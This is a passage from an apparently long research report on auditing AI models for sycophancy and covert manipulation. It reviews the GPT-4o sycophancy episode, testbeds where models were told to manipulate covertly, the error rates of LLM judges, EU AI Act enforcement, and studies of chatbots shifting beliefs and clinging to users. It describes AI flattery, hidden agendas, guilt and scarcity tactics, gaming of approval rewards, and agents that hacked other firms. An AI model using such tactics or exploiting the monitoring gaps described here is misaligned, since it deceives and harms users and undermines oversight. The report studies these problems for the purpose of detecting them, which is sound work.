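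Changes that look harmless individually could combine in this way, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose the main reward gives an honest answer 0.9 and a flattering one 0.7, while users' ratings give them 0.5 and 0.8. Moving a quarter of the total weight from the main reward to the ratings leaves the honest answer ahead by 0.075. A second change of the same size, tested alone, also leaves it ahead. With both changes, the main reward and the ratings have equal weight, and the flattering answer scores higher by 0.05.

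It isn't clear whether the April update introduced user ratings as a reward or only increased their influence. Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI employee quoted in *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem*, understood the longer post to mean that OpenAI had never before used thumbs-up data as an additional reward. But the earlier post describes such ratings as part of how the company normally teaches its models.

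Other research suggests that rewarding approval may not be the only cause of sycophancy. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) measured sycophancy at each stage of training in three open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, using three benchmarks. Before preference training began, the models already had at least 92% of their later sycophancy score. Preference training raised the score in only four of the nine model-benchmark pairs, by an average of 4.2 percentage points. Much of the sycophancy appeared during supervised fine-tuning.

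This doesn't rule out human approval as the original source. Much of the fine-tuning data came from larger models that had already undergone preference training, so the smaller models may have inherited their sycophancy. Yang and colleagues also found that the preferred answers in the preference data were, on average, closer to the models' internal representation of sycophancy than the rejected answers were. And preference training on a standard dataset may have a weaker effect than directly rewarding a model for users' ratings.

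The findings matter for GPT-4o because each of OpenAI's major updates involves new post-training, which normally includes supervised fine-tuning on example answers as well as reinforcement learning. New example answers could therefore have contributed to the change. OpenAI could separate the causes by training versions that each leave out one part of the update and measuring their sycophancy, but its posts don't report such an experiment.

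### Which audit would have caught it

Testing for flattery is the obvious way to detect the problem with GPT-4o, but the choice of test matters because different kinds of sycophancy can move in opposite directions. Sycophancy benchmarks had existed for years, and the problem was noticeable enough for OpenAI to identify it within days of the release. Yang and colleagues measured how often models abandoned a correct answer when a user objected, and separately how often they validated users or avoided challenging them. In Tülu 3, supervised fine-tuning reduced the rate of abandoned answers from 59.0% to 50.9% but raised the rate of validating or not challenging users from 47.5% to 74.5%. Much of what went wrong with GPT-4o was of this second kind, so a test of factual answers might have shown an improvement.

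An auditor who did not already suspect flattery could still have applied one of the model diffing methods described earlier to the new and previous versions' answers to ordinary prompts. If the new version praised users much more often, the comparison would probably have shown it. Someone would still have had to recognise this as a problem. The expert testers had noticed a change in tone, and OpenAI released the model anyway.

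Detecting the flattery probably didn't require long conversations, but they could have shown how it affected users over time. OpenAI said in its earlier post that it hadn't fully accounted for how people's interactions with ChatGPT change. *FIGS* (2026), a test of sycophancy over several turns, explains that user pressure can't build up in a mostly single-turn test such as SycoBench-600. It also notes that influential earlier studies didn't separate acknowledging a user's concern from endorsing an unsupported claim. An audit of GPT-4o would have needed this distinction, because a kind reply to an anxious user isn't necessarily sycophantic.

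OpenAI has since developed a method that compares model versions using real conversations. Marcus Williams and Micah Carroll, who led the experiment with simulated users, co-wrote the paper describing it, *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues). The researchers take recent ChatGPT conversations, remove identifying information, cut each one off after a user's message and have the unreleased model write the next reply. Automated graders then look for known problems and new ones.

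The researchers used this method to predict how often GPT-5.4 would misbehave in 20 ways, including producing sexual content and deceiving users about tools. When a problem's frequency changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the method predicted the direction of change correctly in 12 of 13 comparable cases, against 7 of 13 for a set of deliberately difficult prompts. Its worst estimate was too low by a factor of 21. Because the conversations come from real users, susceptible people would appear in roughly their true proportion, provided they allow OpenAI to use their data. An auditor would still have to examine the model's replies to these people separately to find out whether it targets them. The method generates only one new reply, so it can't show how a new model would change a user's behaviour over a whole conversation.

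### Sycophancy after GPT-4o

OpenAI was measuring sycophancy by August 2025. Its *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports a score of 0.145 for the latest GPT-4o, 0.052 for GPT-5's fast model and 0.040 for its reasoning model, where lower is better. In early A/B tests on real conversations, the fast model gave sycophantic replies 69% less often than GPT-4o to free users and 75% less often to paying users.

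OpenAI achieved this partly by using a sycophancy score as a reward in training, so the published scores should be read with care. In the experiment by Williams and colleagues, safety data improved a model's benchmark results, but the model remained harmful in therapy conversations. The measurements on real conversations are more reassuring, because they don't depend on a fixed set of prompts. But the system card gives only the relative fall, which doesn't show how the remaining sycophantic replies are distributed among users. If the share of sycophantic replies dropped from 8% to 2%, for example, the remaining 2% could be spread evenly or all go to the same few people.

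The system card also describes emotional dependency as hard to measure, partly because it appears to be rare. Two months later, OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* introduced an evaluation for emotional reliance and compared two versions of ChatGPT's default model. OpenAI had worked with more than 170 mental health experts on the newer version, and reports that it gave 65–80% fewer responses that fell short of OpenAI's standards for sensitive conversations.

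In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their internal safety tests on each other's models, according to OpenAI (2025). The models were already public, so the tests couldn't have prevented a release like the April update.

Sycophancy remains common in recent models, according to several evaluations that Yang and colleagues cite. New tests such as *FIGS* and *SPINE* (2026) examine whether models give in when a user keeps up the pressure over many turns. Training language models to be warm can also make them less accurate and more sycophantic, according to a paper published in *Nature* in April 2026 and cited in *Pander Score* (2026). A developer could therefore remove users' ratings from the reward and still make a model sycophantic by training it to be friendlier.

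## Detecting covert influence in a model's text

Auditors have a harder job when they don't know how a model might be influencing its users than when they test for one known kind of influence, such as sycophancy. Srivastav and colleagues tested how well language models do this harder job when reading another model's answers one at a time. The researchers call the target "hidden intentions", meaning covert agendas in a model's output that can steer what users believe or do.

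One classification of covert influence has ten categories: strategic vagueness, unjustified claims of authority, excessive caution, false claims of consensus, unsafe code, commercial manipulation, political manipulation, selective personalisation, emotional manipulation, and disinformation or bias. In commercial manipulation, for example, a cooking assistant might mention a brand of appliance without disclosing that the brand is a sponsor. A model falsely claims consensus when it writes "most people think" without evidence, or presents itself as "a fellow developer". Emotional manipulation includes appeals to fear, guilt or urgency, and artificial bonding.

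To test whether existing models behave in these ways, the researchers wrote five prompts for each category and gave them to three models. Every model produced at least one answer that human annotators assigned to the category. The prompts were designed to bring out the behaviour, so this shows that it occurs but not how often.

### A testbed with known answers

Real conversations don't come with manipulative answers labelled, so Srivastav and colleagues generated labelled examples. They used two small open models, Mistral-7B and Llama 3.2 3B, without further training, and instructed them to be manipulative only when a prompt was about a chosen topic. For commercial manipulation, the model promoted Mercedes whenever someone asked about cars. For emotional manipulation, it made vulnerable users feel guilty about food. Each category also had a second version on a different topic, such as promoting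 Lenovo laptops or inducing guilt about work.

The testbed has 4,000 prompts, 400 in each of ten categories, and half of them trigger the behaviour. Each answer's label records whether the researchers' system had triggered the behaviour. Three annotators who couldn't see the labels checked 40 answers per category, and their majority verdict matched the label for 380 of the 400.

The researchers first trained a conventional classifier for each category on numerical representations of the text. These classifiers worked well on topics from their training data but often failed on new ones. For example, a classifier trained on needless refusals to discuss pizza had to detect needless refusals to discuss plants. For several categories, the F1 score, which combines precision with the share of cases found, fell below 0.15 out of 1. The classifiers also flagged harmless answers that resembled manipulative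 ones only in vocabulary or style.

### What the judges needed to know

Eleven LLM judges then read each prompt and answer. Srivastav and colleagues described the category to look for in one version of the test and asked about manipulation in general in another. They also gave three of the judges all ten definitions at once. In the table, the false-positive rate is the share of clean answers that the judge flagged, and the false-negative rate is the share of manipulative answers that it missed.

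| Judge | What it was told | False-positive rate | False-negative rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | The category | 0.10 | 0.12 |
| GPT-4.1 | All ten categories | 0.29 | 0.09 |
| GPT-4.1 | No category | 0.19 | 0.20 |
| GPT-5.4 | The category | 0.11 | 0.18 |
| GPT-5.4 | All ten categories | 0.21 | 0.18 |
| GPT-5.4 | No category | 0.10 | 0.27 |
| o3 | The category | 0.10 | 0.22 |
| o3 | All ten categories | 0.13 | 0.33 |
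| o3 | No category | 0.03 | 0.52 |

o3 missed more than half of the manipulative answers when it was given no category to look for. GPT-5.4, a newer model than GPT-4.1, raised fewer false alarms but missed more. Some false alarms may be correct detections, because an answer that is clean for one category can show a different kind of manipulation. This can't explain the missed cases.

The judges also differed greatly in how readily they flagged an answer. With no category, Claude Opus 4 missed only 2% of the manipulative answers but flagged 66% of the clean ones, nearly the reverse of o3's pattern. Signal detection theory has a measure, d′, that separates a judge's ability from its readiness to flag:

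$$d'=z(1-\text{FNR})-z(\text{FPR})$$

Here FNR and FPR are the false-negative and false-positive rates, and z converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on a bell curve. When the judge isn't told the category, d′ is about 1.6 for Opus 4, 1.7 for GPT-4.1, 1.8 for o3 and 1.9 for GPT-5.4. Telling GPT-4.1 the category raises its d′ to 2.5. These figures are rough because they come from error rates averaged over ten categories, but they suggest that telling a judge what to look for helps more than choosing a better judge.

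Giving the judge the whole list of categories didn't help as much as naming the right one. An auditor could run ten separate checks, one per category, but their false positives would add up. If each check wrongly flagged 10% of clean answers, and these errors were independent, the ten checks together would flag about 65% of clean answers.

Extra reasoning didn't reliably help either. Srivastav and colleagues read the reasoning of one judge, QwQ-32B, and found that it frequently led the model to treat manipulative answers as harmless.

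### Why most flags are wrong when manipulation is rare

Half the answers in the testbed are manipulative, but in ordinary use the share is probably much smaller. This share, the prevalence π, affects how far an auditor can trust a flag. Precision is the probability that a flagged answer really is manipulative:

$$\text{Precision}(\pi)=\frac{\text{TPR}\cdot\pi}{\text{TPR}\cdot\pi+\text{FPR}\cdot(1-\pi)}$$

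When told the category, GPT-4.1 has a true-positive rate (TPR, or one minus the false-negative rate) of 0.88, meaning it flags 88% of manipulative answers. Suppose it reads 10,000 answers, of which 100 are manipulative. It would flag 88 of those, along with 990 of the 9,900 clean answers, so only 88 of its 1,078 flags would be correct, a precision of about 8%. If only 0.1% of answers were manipulative, precision would be below 1%. In the balanced testbed, where half the answers are manipulative, the same judge has a precision of 90%.

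The false-positive rate would have to fall from 10% to about 0.9% for half the flags to be correct at 1% prevalence. The testbed is too small to show that a judge has reached this rate in any one category, because each category has only 200 clean answers. A judge that flagged none of them could still plausibly have a true false-positive rate as high as 1.5%.

Errors in the labels make the judges look somewhat worse than they are. The annotators disagreed with 5% of the labels they checked. If those labels were wrong, and the mistakes were spread evenly and unrelated to the judge's errors, GPT-4.1's precision at 1% prevalence would be about 14% instead of 8%, so most of its flags would still be wrong.

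Srivastav and colleagues calculated these effects from the balanced testbed and didn't test the judges on a set in which manipulation was rare. The calculation assumes that judges make mistakes on ordinary answers as often as on the testbed's clean ones. They may make them more or less often, since ordinary requests range from spelling corrections to advice about a divorce.

### Asking about the model instead of each answer

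An auditor often only wants to know whether a model manipulates users at all. This is easier than identifying every manipulative answer, because comparing many answers can reveal a difference even if most individual flags are wrong. Srivastav and colleagues leave such audits to future work, so the calculations here are this report's own.

Suppose the auditor has GPT-4.1, told the category, read answers from the suspect model and from a clean reference model. It flags 10% of the reference model's answers. If 1% of the suspect model's answers are manipulative, it flags

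$$0.88\times0.01+0.10\times0.99=10.78\%$$

To have an 80% chance of detecting this rise with a one-sided test at the 5% significance level, the auditor needs about 18,900 answers from each model. This large sample is practical because a language model reads the answers. At a prevalence of 0.1%, the auditor needs about 1.8 million answers from each.

An auditor who doesn't know the category would need about 52,000 answers from each model with GPT-4.1 as the judge, but about 19,000 with o3. o3 misses half the manipulative answers, but it raises so few false alarms that a small increase in flags is easier to see.

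The comparison assumes that the judge is equally likely to flag a clean answer from either model. If a warmer or more confident style raises the suspect model's false-positive rate from 10.0% to just 10.8%, the auditor will get the same result without any manipulation. The comparison also assumes that the reference model is free of the behaviour, that the answers are independent, and that the judge's error rates carry over from the testbed.

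Human reviewers could check whether the extra flags are real. Among 200 flagged answers drawn at random from the suspect model, about 16 should be manipulative, while the reference model's flagged answers should include none. A random sample of 200 from all the suspect model's answers, flagged or not, would contain about two manipulative ones. The judge's 8% precision is too low to justify blocking answers automatically, but flagging makes human review about eight times as productive.

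To find out which users are affected, the auditor has to compare flag rates for different groups. A low overall rate can hide a small group who get manipulative answers every time, as in the experiment by Williams and colleagues. Comparing groups can also make individual flags more useful, because if half the answers to one group are manipulative, about 90% of the flags in that group will be correct.

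### Recognising a tactic or inferring a goal

Srivastav and colleagues acknowledge that the boundaries between helpful persuasion, appropriate personalisation and covert manipulation depend on the user and the situation, and that defining manipulation-free behaviour is an open research question. They give "I worry about you" as an example of using empathy to win a user's trust, but it could be part of a good reply to someone who hasn't eaten for two days. Similarly, "It depends" can be an evasion or the correct answer, depending on the question.

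The testbed avoids this difficulty because the researchers know when their instructions called for manipulation. Auditors have no such knowledge about an ordinary chatbot's answer. They can ask several people to label it, but the labelers might agree about its tone and still be wrong about its purpose.

Covert influence can be hard to distinguish from a model's mistakes. In the researchers' survey of existing models, a user asked whether to recommend Chevrolet or Dongfeng to friends who wanted a cheap, practical car, and a small DeepSeek model referred to "Cheapskate Chevrolet". The researchers present this as commercial manipulation, but the model has only 1.5 billion parameters and may have garbled the request for something cheap, so this one odd phrase is very weak evidence that it was promoting Dongfeng.

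Each category has a "manipulation goal", such as protecting an institution's reputation in the case of excessive caution. These goals are the researchers' account of what each tactic could achieve, and the judges didn't have to infer them. The experiment therefore mainly tests whether judges can recognise tactics that researchers openly planted. Finding a model's implicit goal would mean explaining a pattern across many answers, such as the kitchen shop assistant's slight preference for the sponsor's mixer.

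Srivastav and colleagues regard their results as a best case for detection because the manipulation is overt, fits a defined category and takes place in a single answer. This is convincing for a judge that reads one answer at a time, since subtler manipulation should be harder to recognise. But the results don't limit what an audit can achieve with better evidence, because the judges had no reference model, training data or collection of answers to compare.

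### What the EU AI Act prohibits

The difficulty of detection matters for Article 5 of the EU AI Act, which bans certain uses of AI outright. Article 5(1)(a) covers harmful manipulation. The European Commission's *EU Commission guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act*, issued in February 2025, set out four conditions that must all be met:

1. Someone places an AI system on the market, puts it into service or uses it.
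2. The system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
3. The techniques have the objective or the effect of materially distorting people's behaviour. They must appreciably impair people's ability to make an informed decision, and lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have made.
4. The distorted behaviour causes significant harm, or is reasonably likely to.

There must also be a plausible causal link between the technique, the change in behaviour and the harm. The harm can be physical, psychological, financial or economic.

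The manipulation doesn't have to be intentional. According to the guidelines, a system may learn manipulative techniques from examples in its training data, or because manipulation can "game" RLHF. They also say that a system may have a manipulative objective among its "implicit objectives", even if nobody programmed it. An audit of implicit goals could therefore provide relevant evidence. But a manipulative effect is enough on its own, so an authority doesn't have to establish what the model was optimising for.

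Authorities also don't have to wait for the harm to happen. They can rely on scientific knowledge, the circumstances of the case and information about how the system affects people in practice. They normally consider the effect on an average member of the group, but can look at particular individuals when the manipulation is personalised. The Commission draws on EU consumer law, which doesn't require an authority to prove that a certain percentage of consumers were misled.

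A provider has some protection if the manipulation is incidental and the provider took appropriate steps to prevent significant harm. An audit before release could therefore be important evidence of what the provider could have foreseen.

Article 5(1)(b) bans systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation. Like the first ban, it applies only if the system materially distorts behaviour and causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to. Loneliness doesn't count as such a situation, though exploiting it may still violate the first ban. The maximum fine under either ban is €35 million or, for a company, 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Because the penalties are severe, the Commission wants authorities to interpret the bans narrowly.

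The requirement of significant harm excludes much covert influence. An AI shopping assistant that slightly favours one of five equally good mixers is unlikely to break Article 5, even if it conceals the sponsorship. Srivastav and colleagues overlook this requirement when they discuss a report about mental health chatbots that operators had prompted to promote drugs without disclosing the advertising. They write that such incidents "directly violate" the Act, but an authority would still have to show that the promotion distorted users' decisions and was reasonably likely to cause significant harm. It could well show this for vulnerable patients, since one of the Commission's examples is a therapy chatbot that influences people with mental disabilities to buy expensive medical products.

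Srivastav and colleagues also argue that the ban on manipulation will be unenforceable unless regulators specify what reliable detection means in practice. Their results show that a regulator couldn't enforce the ban by having a language model scan conversations and treating every flag as a violation. But Article 5 doesn't require a regulator to find every manipulative answer. An investigation can begin with a complaint and use evidence that outsiders lack. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* explains that the AI Office, the Commission's enforcement body, can request documentation from companies. For systems under its exclusive supervision, it can also inspect a company's premises and interview people. These include systems built by the same company as the underlying model, which seems to cover ChatGPT.

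### Enforcement so far

Article 5 has applied since 2 February 2025, but the rules for enforcing it took effect only on 2 August 2026, according to the European Commission's *Report adopted pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2026). Member states consulted for the report said they had too little practical experience to judge whether the bans worked. The Commission thinks the most harmful companion and therapy chatbots could already fall under Article 5, and plans to monitor them closely.

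The first formal requests for information followed on 29 August 2026. According to Mondaq, one set concerned the safety and security of general-purpose models, and the other went to more than 30 companies that had not published detailed summaries of their training data. In October, *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) cited a Euronews report that the AI Office was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic after their agents had hacked other firms. Lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers those incidents.

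None of these actions concerns manipulation. A search for cases under Article 5(1)(a) up to early December 2026 found none, although the authorities may have complaints or inquiries they haven't made public.

On 2 December 2026, two more bans took effect under Article 5, on systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent. According to The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026), people can complain to the authorities or go directly to court.

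These bans should be easier to enforce than the one on manipulation. *AI Act Prohibitions And Marking Deadline* (2026), an analysis by the Irish law firm William Fry, explains that a system not intended for such material can still be illegal if the material is a foreseeable and reproducible output and the safeguards are inadequate. An inspector can test this by prompting the system and examining the images. To prove manipulation, an authority also needs evidence of how the system's answers affect, or are likely to affect, the people who read them.

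## Measuring whether a model changed what people believe

Saying that a model influenced someone means that it caused them to believe something they would not otherwise have believed. A transcript alone can't establish this. A customer who leaves the kitchen shop convinced that the sponsor's mixer is best may have arrived with that opinion, or might have formed it anyway after reading a few reviews.

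Nobody can observe the same customer both with and without the conversation, so researchers compare groups. If Y(M) is what a person believes after talking to model M, and Y(C) is what the same person would believe under some comparison C, the average effect is

$$\mathbb{E}[Y(M)]-\mathbb{E}[Y(C)]$$

Randomly assigning people to M or C makes the two groups alike on average in every other respect, so the difference between their average beliefs estimates the effect. Because this estimate depends on both conditions, changing C can change it as much as changing the model can.

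### The choice of comparison

Tappin argues in *Are AI Chatbots Harmful or Beneficial?* that the choice of comparison can determine both the size of a chatbot's effect and whether it looks helpful, neutral or harmful. In two experiments he cites, people who asked ChatGPT about US crime rates and vaccine safety ended up with more accurate beliefs than people who looked nothing up, and about as accurate as those of people who searched the internet. But a 2026 review of experiments that compared chatbots with material written by scientific experts found that the chatbots sometimes left people with less accurate beliefs. Most of this research used older versions of ChatGPT, and the comparisons come from different studies, so the pattern may not hold for current models.

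Tappin applies the same argument to a study in *Science* that called AI sycophancy harmful. Participants talked to a chatbot about a real conflict in their lives. Those who had a sycophantic chatbot were more convinced that they were right than those who had a non-sycophantic one. In one experiment, the non-sycophantic chatbot had instructions to treat the user's actions as morally unacceptable. The study compares more sycophancy with less, so it doesn't show what would happen if people took the same conflict to a spouse or friend, who might also take their side.

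The right comparison depends on the question. Researchers studying how chatbots affect society need to know what people would do without them. An auditor looking for an objective perturbation has a narrower question, and would naturally compare the updated model with the reference model. If customers who talk to the new shop assistant think better of the sponsor's mixer than customers who talk to the old one, the update changed their beliefs.

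A legal test of whether an AI changed someone's decision also needs a baseline. Article 5 of the EU AI Act refers to a decision that people would not otherwise have taken, but Tappin found nothing in the Act or its guidelines that specifies the baseline. The baseline could be no AI at all, another version of the same system, or other sources of advice.

### Hidden incentives in everyday advice

In *The Hidden Puppet Master*, Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues (2026) measured people's beliefs before and after they talked with a model that had a hidden incentive. Their dataset, PUPPET, contains conversations between GPT-4o and 1,035 people in the US and UK. Each participant chose an everyday question, such as whether to start investing, and rated a related statement from 0 to 100. After a conversation of 5 to 10 turns, they rated it again.

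The hidden incentives were of five kinds:

- making the user dependent on the model or keeping them engaged
- putting productivity ahead of wellbeing
- extracting personal data
- selling something
- steering what the user thinks about an issue

Each had a harmful version and a prosocial one. For someone who felt lonely, the harmful version aimed to make the person rely on the AI, while the prosocial version aimed to support them without making them dependent on it.

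The researchers randomly assigned participants to six conditions. In four, the model had either a harmful or a prosocial incentive, and either used the participant's profile or gave generic answers. In the other two, the model gave balanced advice, with or without the profile. When the model had an incentive, the researchers instructed it to conceal the incentive and gave it three randomly chosen tactics at every turn, such as guilt or false scarcity. It could use one or none.

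Beliefs moved by an average of 15.7 points in either direction. A smaller replication with Gemini 2.5 Flash and 115 participants found 15.8. Neither figure measures the effect of manipulation, because both average over all six conditions, including the neutral ones, and ignore direction, so opposite movements add up instead of cancelling out. Random error in the ratings also counts as movement. If nobody's belief changed but each rating had a random error with a standard deviation of 10 points, two ratings by the same person would still differ by about 11 points on average.

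The average signed change was much smaller. Shen and colleagues report a standardised effect of 0.148 and a standard deviation of 22.4, which imply a rise of about 3 points. This average is also hard to interpret because harmful and prosocial incentives often pushed in opposite directions. The paper doesn't give the average change for each condition, which an auditor would most want to know.

Participants in the harmful conditions had about twice the odds of moving towards the belief that the incentive favoured (odds ratio 2.01), which is the best evidence that the incentives mattered. If a third of people would otherwise have moved that way, doubling the odds raises the share to a half. However, the effect against a neutral assistant would be smaller if the comparison group included people whom the model had steered the other way.

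A shift towards the "harmful" belief isn't always harmful. For example, one of the statements was that AI can provide emotional or mental health support, which a well-informed person could reasonably believe.

### How much a transcript reveals about belief change

Shen and colleagues then tested whether existing tools for detecting manipulation could estimate from a transcript how far someone's belief had moved. They used GPT-4o to apply the tools' prompts to all 1,035 conversations. The strongest correlation with the size of the shift was only 0.137, for a general rating of persuasiveness. The other scores, which included measures of deception, manipulation and unethical strategies, had correlations between −0.05 and 0.04.

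Asking a model to predict the shift directly worked better. Four models read each conversation along with the person's initial rating and predicted the final rating. The rank correlations between predicted and actual change ranged from 0.36 to 0.44. Adding the participant's demographics, personality and values made little difference for most models.

These predictions are less useful than the correlations suggest. Without the profiles, GPT-4o's predictions were off by 14.3 points on average. A rule that always predicted no change would be off by 15.7 points, the average size of the shift. The other three models were off by between 15.6 and 16.6 points, which is about the same as that rule or slightly worse. Their predictions contained some information about who would move and in which direction, but were inaccurate about how far. Some of this information may have come from the initial rating,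 since a person who starts at 95 has little room to move up.

As Shen and colleagues point out, the detectors may be able to detect manipulation despite their low scores. A reader can ignore a manipulative sentence, and a balanced answer can change someone's mind for good reasons. Random error in the ratings would also limit any tool's score.

An audit that only reads transcripts can show what a model attempted, but not how much it changed people's beliefs. Judges with fewer false alarms wouldn't solve this. A company that followed up only the flagged conversations that looked most manipulative could easily miss the users whose beliefs had changed most. It would do better to choose conversations by how much it predicts the users' beliefs changed, and to ask some users directly.

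Averaging the predictions over thousands of conversations would remove much of the random error but not the bias. Llama-3.1-70B overestimated belief change by 2.8 points overall, and its predictions were significantly worse when the incentive was harmful. An auditor who used its predictions to compare two versions of an assistant could mistake this bias for a difference in influence.

Even a model's attempts to change beliefs can be easy to underestimate. In a small sample of conversations, when the model had a hidden incentive, human annotators rated how strongly it pursued that incentive at 4.54 out of 5. An LLM judge with the same instructions gave an average of 2.17.

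### Capability, propensity and effect

Studies of a model's influence on people can measure its capability, propensity or effect. Capability is how well the model can influence people when instructed to. Propensity is how often it does so in normal use without such instructions. Effect is how much the people who used it changed. A study can provide strong evidence about one of these and almost none about the others.

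*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) directly tests models' ability to persuade, in four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a UK policy position before and after a text conversation with an AI model instructed to persuade them, a human persuader, or, in the control group, a chatbot that discussed something unrelated to politics.

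The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, among them four world champions, who chose the topics, prepared for about eight hours and could earn bonuses. They moved people 8.3 points more than the control conversation, which was small talk. The AI models moved people about 13 points more than small talk did, but 4.6 points more than the debaters did. In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Those who had talked to Claude Opus 4.6 gave 14.7 pence more on average than those who had talked to professional canvassers.

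The AI's advantage seems to come from how much information it delivers. It wrote 294 words per message almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had received extra coaching. The number of factual claims in a conversation predicted its effect better than the number of accurate claims, and participants were very poor at spotting which partners made false claims. An auditor can use transcripts to check claims that the reader accepted.

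A model can also change opinions without holding a conversation. *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues, 2023) reports an early experiment in which 1,506 people were asked to write a short post about whether social media is good for society. A third wrote alone. The others had a writing assistant based on GPT-3, with a hidden prompt telling it to argue either that social media is good or that it is bad.

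In a survey afterwards, 45% of those with the favourable assistant said social media was good for society, compared with 35% of those who wrote alone. This is a standardised effect of 0.22, and the critical assistant's was 0.19 in the other direction. Since the favourable and critical groups both had an assistant, the gap between them must come from its slant and not from using one. The researchers didn't measure opinions beforehand, in case stating a view made people stick to it, so they can compare groups but can't say which individuals changed their minds.

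Few participants noticed the slant. Only 10% said the assistant's suggestions were unbalanced when it agreed with them, and 30% said so when it disagreed. Auditors therefore can't rely on users to report this kind of influence.

In both of these experiments, researchers told the model to take a side. To measure propensity, they have to observe the model without instructing it to do so. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) did this with six companion apps, which offer users a chatbot as a friend or partner. GPT-4o played the user, exchanged four messages with the chatbot and then said goodbye, 200 times per app. Across five of the apps, 37.4% of the replies to the goodbye used emotional manipulation to delay the user's departure, with rates from 13.5% for Chai to 59% for PolyBuzz. The sixth, a wellness app called Flourish, produced no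 such replies.

To measure the effect of such replies, De Freitas and colleagues ran a separate experiment in which 1,161 adults talked to a chatbot for 15 minutes and then said goodbye. People who got an ordinary farewell in return sent an average of 0.23 further messages, while those told that the chatbot wanted to say one more thing before they left sent 3.60. Other replies, such as "You're leaving already?" and a pretend grab of the user's arm, also kept people longer. The extra messages seemed to come from curiosity or anger, depending on the reply, and not from enjoyment. In a sample of people who kept writing after a manipulative reply, 75.4% repeated that they wanted to leave.

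This is an effect on behaviour, and the researchers didn't test whether anyone's beliefs changed. The comparison message, "Goodbye and take care", also doesn't invite an answer the way a promise to say one more thing does. Comparing that promise with a friendly question such as "Same time tomorrow?" would show how much of the difference comes from manipulation and how much from ordinary politeness.

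| Study | Source of the model's behaviour | What the researchers measured | What it provides evidence of |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hackenburg and colleagues | Instructions to persuade | Attitudes and donations | Capability, and effect on participants |
| Jakesch and colleagues | Hidden prompt to take a side | Opinions in posts and a survey | Capability, and effect on participants |
| Shen and colleagues | Hidden incentive in four of six conditions | Belief ratings before and after | Capability, and effect on participants |
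| De Freitas and colleagues, app audit | The apps' normal settings | Share of manipulative farewells | Propensity |
| De Freitas and colleagues, experiment | Farewell written by the researchers | Messages and time after goodbye | Effect of the tactic |

None of these studies shows what a model's own goal is. In three of them, the researchers supplied the goal in the instructions, so success shows that the model can pursue it but not that it would do so without being told. The app audit comes closer, because the researchers didn't tell the chatbots to cling to the simulated user. But a company could have asked for such replies in its system prompt, or trained the model to lengthen conversations. The model could also be imitating possessive characters from fiction. Flourish's record suggests the behaviour is avoidable, but the apps differ in too many ways to show what causes it.

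Effects are an even weaker guide to goals. A model that aims only to answer the question can change many beliefs by providing information, and a model that is trying to manipulate people can fail. To connect an effect to a goal, an auditor has to vary what would serve the goal. If the shop changes sponsors and its customers' opinions shift to favour the new sponsor's mixers, information about mixers becomes a poor explanation for the shift.

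### Influence that builds up over months

Shen and colleagues measured beliefs immediately after a single conversation, and Jakesch and colleagues surveyed participants in the same session, so neither study shows whether the shifts lasted even a day. Hackenburg and colleagues followed up with their participants in September 2026. Among the 2,782 who rated the policies again, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 after 5 to 10 months. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero. In the donation experiment, neither effect was detectable after about four and a half months.

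The decline is reassuring about a single conversation, but people talk to the same assistant again and again. Suppose a customer has one conversation a month, each moves their belief by half a point, and a fraction ρ of the accumulated shift survives until the next one. In the long run, the shift approaches

$$\frac{0.5}{1-\rho}$$

If the fall from 12.9 to 1.9 took ten months and the effect shrank by the same proportion each month, ρ is about 0.83 and the shift levels off at just under 3 points. The same two measurements also fit an effect that fades quickly at first and leaves about 15% behind permanently. In that case the shift keeps growing by about 0.9 points a year for as long as the conversations continue.

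Both calculations assume that every conversation has the same effect. People may learn to discount the assistant, or trust it more as they get to know it. Hackenburg and colleagues list the effect of repeated conversations as a question for future research. De Freitas and colleagues found that the promise of one more thing worked equally well after 5 and 15 minutes of chat, but this is little evidence of what happens in a relationship that lasts a year.

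Half a point is also far too small to notice in one conversation. To detect slow influence, auditors have to follow the same people over time, and they need a comparison group because news and advertising will change people's beliefs too.

### Testing a suspect model on people

The obvious experiment is to give a suspect model to half of a group of volunteers, but this harms them if the suspicion is right. Shen and colleagues had approval from an ethics board to deceive participants about the incentives, avoided topics such as self-harm, and explained the deception at the end. They acknowledge that their data may underestimate how strong manipulation can be because they left out high-stakes situations.

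Mild material can still upset people. After the farewell experiment, one participant wrote on Reddit that the chatbot's reply reminded them of a former partner who had threatened suicide. Auditors most need to learn about the people most at risk, since a model may target them, as the model trained on user feedback did with a small group of susceptible users. Excluding these people from a study protects them but can make a dangerous model look safe. Telling participants the truth afterwards may not fully undo the influence, since most people in the e-book experiment kept their sponsored books after learning about the sponsorship.

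Publishing the data can also be dangerous, because someone could use transcripts labelled with their persuasive effect to train a more persuasive model. Hackenburg and colleagues published only 24 example transcripts, partly for this reason.

Taking a model away avoids some of these problems, and nobody gets more exposure than they already had. Social media researchers have run deactivation experiments, in which some users agree to stop using a platform for a while, and Tappin suggests similar experiments for chatbots. However, the volunteers may differ from people who would refuse to give up their chatbot, and some will switch to another one. Diaries, or short questions sent to people's phones during the day, could record what they do instead.

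### What logs and randomised deployment could add

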